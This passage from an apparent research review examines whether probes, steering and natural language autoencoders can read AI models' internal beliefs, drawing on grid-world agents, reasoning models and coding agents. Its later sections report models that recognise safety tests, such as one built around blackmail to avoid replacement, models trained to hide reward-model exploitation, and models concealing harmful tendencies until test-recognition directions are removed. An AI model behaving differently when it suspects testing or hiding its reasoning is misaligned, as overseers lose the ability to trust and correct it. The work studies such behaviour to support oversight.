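| Belief–action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The decoded belief became less sharp after reasoning: its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability, rose. The position probe's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among the 39 open cells. Its top prediction was within one cell of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs but did not sharpen its estimate of the state.

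### Does the smaller gap show better use of beliefs?

A less certain belief can reduce the gap by itself. When a belief is spread over many states, the expected values of different actions move closer together, so a poor choice seems to lose less value. In the corridor, suppose the probability that the key is on the right drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and the agent still makes the mistake of going left. Going right is now worth 6 and going left 4, so R drops from 6 to 2. I rises from 2 to 4, and the total falls from 8 to 6. All three changes have the same sign as those in the grid world, although the agent's action is no better.

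Okcu and colleagues also report results for the 2,465 decisions in which every probe's best guess was right both before and after reasoning. The gap fell there too, from 0.514 to 0.288, but the entropy still rose, from 1.106 to 1.811, so the same explanation remains possible. A fairer test would score both sets of actions against one fixed belief, which could be based on the agent's true position, since the experimenters know it.

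The fitted values are another weak point. In states that weren't used for fitting, they predicted only 29.2% of the actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four actions would give 25%. If the values describe the agent's preferences badly, an action can seem inconsistent with them even if the agent is acting on its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the two sets of values separately, so the two gaps may not be in the same units.

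Reasoning probably did help the agent. Without it, the model had a strong bias towards moving right, which can't have suited most positions. But the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 is not a reliable measure of how much better the agent used its beliefs with reasoning.

The probes may also not have decoded beliefs at all. The prompt includes the agent's position on the grid and whether it has the key. A probe on the last tokens of the prompt may have recovered a copy of this text, which would explain its 100% accuracy on key possession. The median reasoning trace had 1,480 tokens, and by the end of it the hidden states may have contained less of the original grid. The agent's position was still in the prompt, so the model had no reason to become uncertain about it, and the higher entropy may reflect the probe's uncertainty more than the model's.

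In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied strategic games and checked whether their linear probe on hidden states was only recovering information copied from the prompt. They trained a second linear predictor directly on the information in the prompt. It predicted an opponent's fixed strategy nearly as well as the probe did, because that strategy is close to a simple count of past moves. But it was near chance at identifying an opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, which the probe could decode, so the hidden states contained something that the model had computed.

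The models still made poor use of this information. Sobotka and colleagues calculate that the models would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games if they had acted optimally on the decoded beliefs. Steering the hidden states towards particular beliefs had only a weak effect on the models' actions. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt had a stronger effect, but didn't consistently increase payoffs. This suggests that the models had some trouble working out the best response. A player can believe that an opponent usually bluffs, take that into account and still miscalculate the best move. Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in the game-theory sense of a probability over hidden facts, and note that this may not match the philosophical sense.

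### Reported walls and the timing of the choice

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model questions about the grid, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. In three cases that they examined closely, the agent chose to move into a wall, and the model correctly reported that this direction was blocked. That report came from a separate query that asked directly about the wall. The model could identify the wall when asked, but it may not have done so when it chose its move, so these cases don't establish that the agent ignored its own belief.

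The reports were often more accurate than the probes. On 15 matched states, the model's answers about walls were right in every direction, while probes on the hidden states from the original decision were 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the direction. The model may therefore have worked out some of the answers only when asked. Similarly, a coding agent that admits under questioning that its fix doesn't work may have discovered the problem while answering.

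To find out when the agent settled on an action, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced it to choose. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred action never changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the action the agent eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 decisions, the text contained an identifiable statement of the choice, which almost always came after commitment, by a median of 523 tokens.

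"Commitment" may suggest more finality than the data support. Okcu and colleagues identify the commitment point in retrospect, and every decision has one by definition. The preferred action changed six times on average before that point, and even when the eventual action already had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance of another change.

Okcu and colleagues asked the model about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door throughout its reasoning for 46 decisions. Its preferred action changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of these six reports changed in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). If corrected beliefs had caused the changes in action, the reports should have changed at the same time. In 66 of 161 changes from a good action to a bad one, all six reports remained correct.

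However, the six questions cover only the agent's immediate surroundings and two facts about its progress. An agent that knows all six answers can still be wrong about which corridor leads to the key. A mistaken belief about the route could well explain a change from a good action to a bad one, but these reports couldn't detect that belief.

### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

Changing the written reasoning strongly affected the agent's choices. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different action. The model then assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action from the decision that supplied the prompt.

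Inserting a single sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed the agent's second choice to be correct often changed its action. The agent switched to its second choice every time if the probability of its eventual action was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. But the inserted sentence names an action, so the agent may simply have followed the suggestion. A false claim about the grid, such as that there is a wall on the right, would better test whether beliefs expressed in the reasoning guide the choice.

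Editing the activations had much less effect. The edits applied to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, before the forced choice. A probe could predict from these tokens how strongly the model favoured one action over the others. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the measured strength of preference, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing a small part of the hidden state with one from another decision never produced the intended action. Replacing the entire state of all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

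The last figure is more positive than it seems. The replacement changed the action in 25.0% of cases, so about five in six of the changes led to the action preferred in the other decision. If the replacement had only disrupted the model, the changes would probably have been spread over the three alternatives, and about one in three would have matched that action. The 12 tokens therefore seem to contain information about the action that the model uses, in a form the simpler edits didn't capture. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing a probe's direction had about as little effect as removing a random one, while swapping complete states had a much larger effect.

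An inserted sentence can affect an agent's next action only by changing the model's activations, so the results don't show that text controls behaviour and activations don't. The sentence changes activations at every layer for the new tokens, and these changes can affect how the model processes all later tokens. The edit to the 12 tokens left the rest of the reasoning in place, and the model could still retrieve its original preference from there. The experiment also had no direction known to work in gpt-oss-20b, so it didn't check whether steering at this location could succeed at all. Okcu and colleagues accept that the negative results apply only to the edits they tried and don't show that the information is unused.

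These interventions also don't test the first half of the study, in which probes decoded the agent's position, key and door, because the edits targeted the agent's preference for an action. A direct test of premise 3 would change the decoded state to indicate that the agent already has the key, then check whether the agent heads for the door.

### States that influence the answer

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* that internal states drive a model's choices. They asked Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B factual questions after giving them a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. The models reasoned freely before giving a final answer.

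To measure the two competing ideas, they used a method called Patchscopes, in which the model translates its own hidden states into text. They took a hidden state from the reasoning and inserted it into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the x. If the continuation mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in that state. The dominance of an idea b is the share of hidden states in which it is present:

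BD(b) = (1 / (N·L)) · Σ ψ(h, b)

where N is the number of positions, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if b is present and 0 otherwise. If Paris appears in 60 of 100 states and New York in 20, the difference in dominance is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

Without a false claim, the median difference in favour of the true answer was 0.45 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama. A false claim reduced it to −0.35 and 0.21. Mentioning the false answer in a neutral sentence also reduced it, but only to 0.34 and 0.49, so some of the effect came from the word alone. The sign of the difference generally matched the answer the model then gave.

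For the intervention, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a hidden state that contained the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly during the reasoning, keeping the length of each edited vector unchanged. This moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer. A shift counted even if the final answer stayed the same.

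The 50% baseline for these rates may be too low. The intervention always favours the answer the model had rejected, and any disturbance that made the model less certain would tend to do the same. A random vector of the same size might therefore succeed more than half the time. The added state could also have led the model to write about New York in its reasoning, and that text may then have changed its answer. The results do support a causal role for these states, but a state from which Patchscopes can extract "New York" may represent only the city, not the proposition that it is the capital of France.

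### Steering towards correct code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that predict or influence whether Gemma-2-2b solves short Python problems. They used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

They describe one feature as a reliable alarm for incorrect code, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of errors that raise an alarm:

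F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The feature predicted failure with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so flagging every problem would give a precision of about 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.824. The feature is therefore no better than flagging everything, as measured by F1, and its AUROC was only about 0.6.

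A different feature affected the code. Adding its direction fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs, significantly more than a control feature did, but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 problems, it would fix about 28 programs and break about 44. When Tahimic and Cheng changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along this direction, 83.6% of the correct programs failed, compared with 19.0% for the control. The model often produced only comments or empty strings. This suggests that the direction is necessary for writing code at all, but doesn't show that it represents whether the code is right. The best predictor was also not the feature with the largest effect, so premises 1 and 3 wouldn't be true of the same state.

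*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a less successful attempt. Of seven ways of choosing a steering direction for correct answers, none consistently improved results on new questions, though the evaluations were small.

Such experiments may also measure the wrong effect. Believing that a program is correct doesn't make anyone better at programming. If a direction represents an agent's belief that its code works, pushing along it should make the agent skip further tests and report success, and the code may well get worse. Pushing the other way should have the opposite effect. The agent's decisions to test and report would measure its belief more directly than the edits Silva and colleagues proposed to observe.

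Steering can work in full coding agents. Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, labelled the steps of agents' runs as overthinking (going over information the agent already has), overacting (calling tools without taking in the results) or well calibrated. Hidden states separated each kind of failure from calibrated steps with an AUROC of about 0.9. While the agents worked, the method measured each step's activation along an overthinking direction and an overacting direction, and pulled it back if it had drifted too far. This raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 points for Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and reduced the number of steps by up to 26%.

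Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* that the right correction changes as an agent works. Further investigation helps when the agent meets an unfamiliar error, but it delays the repair once the agent has enough evidence. Their method chooses among steering policies at each turn, and it did better on two coding benchmarks than applying one policy throughout.

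The directions in these studies describe how an agent approaches its task, and an agent can overthink a working program as easily as a broken one, so the results are not evidence that agents use a belief about their code. But they do show that researchers can change a coding agent's activations throughout a long run without ruining its work, which a test of such a belief would require.

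## Beliefs an agent holds but does not write down

Most coding agents reason in writing before they act, and an overseer can read that text far more easily than activations. Reading activations is worth the extra effort only if they contain something about the agent's view of its task that the text leaves out. The text can lag behind the agent's decisions, as it did with the grid-world agent, which typically settled on a move hundreds of tokens before its reasoning stated the choice.

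### Answers that are decodable before the text reveals them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this lag in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to work out. The researchers cut the written reasoning at many points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer from what came before the cut, using three methods:

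- A probe read the hidden states up to the cut.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning there and made the model choose a letter immediately.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the answer it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if there was no clear sign of one.

A linear probe on single tokens almost completely failed. For DeepSeek-R1 on the recall questions, it predicted the final answer 31.85% of the time, when guessing would achieve about 28%. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which classifies a weighted average of the hidden states of all the tokens so far:

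h̄ = Σ aᵢ·hᵢ, where the weights aᵢ add up to 1

The probe learns which kinds of hidden state to weight heavily, so it can pick out the few tokens that carry the answer. Its accuracy was 87.98%, compared with 28.24% for a copy trained on random labels. When trained only on recall questions, the probe still reached 67.77% on the hard questions. These results are a reason for caution about the negative results on coding agents, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed one token at a time and may have missed information spread over many.

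On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were both accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up only later. On the hard questions, all three methods started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference in a "performativity rate", which compares how fast the accuracy of two methods rises as the reasoning goes on. Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole reasoning while the monitor's climbs from 0.35 to 0.90. The rises are 0.10 and 0.55, so the rate is 0.45. These are the measured rates:

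| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near 0 means that the text and the hidden states became informative at the same pace, but one may still have been more informative than the other. A probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant margin would also produce a rate of 0. The monitor's instructions favored "N/A" over an early guess, so some of the gap on recall questions may come from those instructions rather than from information missing from the text.

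### A predictable answer and a settled belief

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were undecided. Calling it this assumes that a probe that predicts the model's answer has found a belief. A waiter can often predict a regular customer's order before she has thought about it, and a probe might similarly predict a model's answer before the model has formed a belief.

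The evidence here is better than for most probes. Question difficulty can't explain it, because knowing that a question is easy doesn't help to predict whether the answer is A or C. Forced answering also shows, as a probe can't, that the model itself can turn the information into an answer. But a forced answer may reflect only a leaning, which is weaker than a settled belief. Nobody changed the decoded state to see whether the reasoning changed with it, so there is no direct evidence that the model used that state while it wrote.

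The researchers also tested whether the remaining reasoning made a difference. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence in one answer passed a threshold, and took the probe's answer as final. On the recall questions, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the hard questions, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. Most of the later reasoning was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right, but it was not necessarily a pretence, since people also often check answers they are fairly sure of, usually without changing them.

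Sometimes the reasoning that follows a confident probe reading does change the answer. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which would have been right in Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38, the model corrected its reasoning to use Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. An observer who stopped reading at 90% would have wrongly assumed that the remaining reasoning was only for show.

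The results on backtracking also suggest that much of the reasoning is genuine. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. These responses contained 0.020 backtracks, reconsiderations and sudden realisations per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. That is too strong, because the confident responses still had about half the rate of the others. Harder questions could also cause both the uncertainty and the backtracking.

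Within a response, backtracking did not reliably indicate when the model changed its mind. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's output as at other times. The pattern didn't hold for the hard questions, and it changed substantially with a different window or threshold.

Working out whether a fix is correct usually takes several steps, so coding is probably closer to the hard questions, where the answer appeared in the text about as soon as it did in the hidden states. Routine edits may be more like recall. An agent that recognises a familiar bug could settle on a diagnosis immediately and then write a long investigation that never tests it.

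### How a natural language autoencoder works

The attention probe could find an answer only because the researchers knew which four answers were possible. An overseer who doesn't know what an agent might be leaving out needs a more open-ended method. The AI company Anthropic developed one called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. It translates an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Training it takes four steps:

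1. The researchers run the model they want to study, called the target, on a large collection of text. They record its residual stream at one layer, typically two-thirds of the way up, and scale every vector to length 1.

2. They make two copies of the target. One becomes the verbalizer, which receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation. The other becomes the reconstructor, which reads only the explanation and outputs a vector.

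3. They give both copies a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.

4. They train the copies together. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of an activation h, the reconstructor turns z into a vector ĥ, and the verbalizer's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors with a minus sign. Reinforcement learning makes explanations with high rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its own error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start.

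For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2·cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.6 and the reconstructor's error was 0.2, the FVE would be 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67. The warm start brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

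The reward doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while their FVE went up. The researchers tested whether the finished NLAs relied on a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information didn't depend on the exact wording.

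### How accurate the explanations are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these tests. The tests therefore show that the explanations contain information from the activations, but not that the explanations reveal anything the text doesn't.

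A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The NLA started as a copy of the dishonest model, so it may have drawn on what that model had learned as well as on the activations. This does not make the NLA less useful for auditing, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activations contained.

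The explanations also include made-up details. One for a poem about a rabbit quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations were right more often about themes than about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They therefore rely on recurring themes rather than single claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

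An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain each activation. The median coding run in Silva and colleagues' data is 36,000 tokens long, so explaining every token would take about 18 million tokens. In practice, researchers have to choose which parts of a long run to read.

### Signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test

Anthropic used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave differently once deployed. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, it didn't blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

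To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model check the 50 explanations for references to an evaluation. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if they found even one reference. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never expressed any suspicion in writing. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

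The rule of counting any one of 50 explanations makes these percentages sensitive to small errors. If each explanation wrongly refers to an evaluation with probability q, independently of the others, then the share of transcripts that count as aware is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

With q = 0.001 this is about 5%, and with q = 0.006 it is about 26%. Only two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Random errors are therefore rare on ordinary coding work. But the error rate could be higher on text that looks like a benchmark, where a few false references would be enough to produce a substantial figure.

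Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. They compared evaluations with real use, and they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. For instance, they turned an exam question about a chemical compound into a request from someone who had just made it in the laboratory. Measured awareness of being tested stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the differences could have been due to chance.

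In the most informative check, the researchers left the evaluation prompts unchanged and altered the model's activations. They computed the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. Adding this vector while the model worked raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, including sets of exam questions on which the model never mentioned a test, and subtracting it lowered awareness. The explanations therefore depend on something in the activations connected with being tested, not only on the wording of the prompt.

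However, some explanations that counted as aware contained phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a benchmark's format without believing that it is being tested. The measure also missed some awareness. On the blackmail test, the model expressed suspicion in writing more often than the NLA detected it, and even explanations of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but doesn't show how strongly the model believes anything.

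Asking the model whether it thought it was in a test would be easier. But the model might lie, or it could work out the answer from the whole transcript only when asked, as the grid-world agent may have done when asked about walls. The verbalizer sees only one activation at a time, so it has less information to draw new conclusions from.

### Whether the text contains more than the activation

The verbalizer still has all the knowledge of a large language model, and it could combine that knowledge with a vague hint in the activation to write something the target never represented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of it in older translation methods, using facts such as a country's currency. A verbalizer trained to answer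 questions about the activations of Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time. The same model also scored 64% when it was given no activations, only the original text and the question.

Accurate answers in such a test therefore don't show that the information came from the target's activations. Li and colleagues then examined cases in which the verbalizer had knowledge that the target lacked, and found that its descriptions often reflected its own knowledge. An NLA for a coding agent could similarly credit the agent with finding a bug that only the verbalizer had detected.

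Defenders of NLAs can reply that the older methods had no equivalent of the reconstructor. It never receives the original text, so it couldn't reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 unless the explanation contained a lot of information about the activation. Removing true claims from an explanation also harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor relied mostly on the true claims.

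But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Denamganaï (2026) proves this with a relabelling argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "Spanish" whenever the target represented Russian, and "Russian" whenever it represented Spanish. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to swap the two words back, so the reconstruction error would be the same, but a person reading the explanations would get the language wrong every time. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose the swap either, because a paraphrase of "Spanish" still refers to Spanish.

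Wholesale swaps of this kind are unlikely, since other language models can recover many correct facts from the explanations. Invented details are the more practical concern. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models and found that the source text didn't support 76.3% to 92.6% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. In one case, the text gave a singer's stage name and real name. The explanation correctly focused on the real name but offered three different ones, all wrong.

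A language model that read only these same explanations could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. A false detail can help the reconstructor if it is close to the truth. For example, a wrong surname still indicates that the passage is about a name. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed level in the Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model or on how the researchers count claims.

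Lek and colleagues checked whether each claim followed from the source text, so these rates are not error rates for claims about beliefs. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested usually wouldn't follow from the text if the model never wrote the suspicion down, even if the claim were true. The claims that matter most to an overseer are therefore the hardest to check this way. If many of the claims that can be checked are invented, that is a reason to distrust the others, but it doesn't show how many of them are false.

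The reward can also fail to encourage true statements. The best vector a reconstructor can output for a given explanation points along the average of all the activations that fit it. If μ is that average, the smallest possible expected error is

2 − 2·‖μ‖

Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Guessing the average of the four, which is 0, gives an error of 2. Adding the word "horizontal" to the explanation rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of left and right is also 0, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing from a true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor has to remove the noise from a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" identifies the activation as right, and the verbalizer earns a reward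 for including it. In their experiments, this slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in useful information.

### Comparing true explanations with near misses

An overseer needs to distinguish a true account of what the model represents from a false one that sounds similar. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using about 95 real conversations for each. A language model wrote a short true description of each conversation, then several false versions with one or two details changed. For example, "The user asks about trademarks" might become "The user asks about copyright". Another language model then ranked the descriptions using only the NLA's explanation.

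Denamganaï scores each ranking by its gain over a ranking based on an explanation of the wrong conversation. If s is the score with the right explanation and f is the score with a wrong one, then

gain = (s − f) / (1 − f)

For example, if the score was 0.50 with the wrong explanation and 0.56 with the right one, the gain would be 0.06/0.50, or 12%. The measured gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the same model read the conversation itself, the gain was 92% to 100%. The explanations were much more useful for the easier task of identifying which conversation a description belonged to, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. This matches Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own finding that explanations are more reliable on themes than on details.

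In that test, an overseer could have read the conversation instead. Denamganaï therefore added a case in which the conversation doesn't contain the answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, and some prompts included a hint. Denamganaï ran each question again without the hint to establish whether it had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint.

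An explanation that doesn't mention a belief is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it. When researchers already know what question to ask, a simple probe can be more sensitive than an NLA. However, both models in this test were small, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 may well do better, particularly if researchers read explanations at many tokens.

### Checking explanations by other means

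Reconstruction can't confirm individual claims, so the case for NLAs depends largely on whether other methods reach the same conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this in several investigations of Claude Opus 4.6, and those checks are better evidence than the reconstruction scores.

An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations referred to the language well before the model used it, and in one case before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. The verbalizer could hardly have guessed the language by elaborating on the prompt, which gave no good reason to think of Russian.

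In another case, closer to the work of a coding agent, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that result. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

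They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it had more influence on the final answer than a feature for the tool's 492. This confirms that the model had calculated the answer in advance, but the explanation's references to deception remain the verbalizer's interpretation.

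A third investigation tested whether an explanation described something the model was using. The prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's explanation, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty. They passed the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, then steered the model at a single token of the prompt with the difference between the two vectors.

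The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when the researchers added a random vector. The edit contained no reference to odd numbers, so the vector can't simply have made the word "odd" more likely. It appears to have changed the model's choice by changing what the model represented about the reward. This is the kind of evidence premise 3 requires, although the setting was artificial and fragile. The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

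### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), another paper from Anthropic, introduces a method that leaves less room for invention because no second model writes the translation. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. It starts from a matrix of derivatives, which records how a small change in each entry of a hidden state at layer ℓ would change each entry of the final layer's output. The researchers average this matrix over a thousand prompts, over token positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

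J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation h, they multiply it by the averaged matrix and then convert the result into word scores in the way the model itself does:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ·h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the model's table for turning final vectors into scores for each token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the translation. Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out concepts the model could generally talk about, rather than only those that affect its next word in one context.

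When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer. The lens also showed that the model had noticed a bug in code it was reading. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". During safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when researchers removed the corresponding directions from the activations, some models revealed harmful tendencies that they had otherwise concealed. This intervention goes further than the NLA measurements of evaluation awareness because it indicates that recognizing a test influenced the models' behavior.

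A list of words is harder to misread as a complete thought than a fluent paragraph is, but it contains less information. For example, the word "fake" doesn't show whether the model regards the whole situation as fake or only a document within it. The lens works only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also distinguishes the space of vectors that the lens can read from the space in which the model actually thinks, which the lens can only approximate.

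Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version from October 2026, the J++ lens. The original averages over all token positions equally, although some contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mainly discard the noisy clusters. It also changes how the derivatives are calculated and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it the same way. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's preliminary tests, it was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

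### Unwritten reasoning in newer models

More capable models seem to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Boppana and colleagues repeated their experiment on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest, the probe's accuracy on recall questions started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the probe was accurate almost immediately, probably because that model already knew many of the answers that the smallest had to work out in text.

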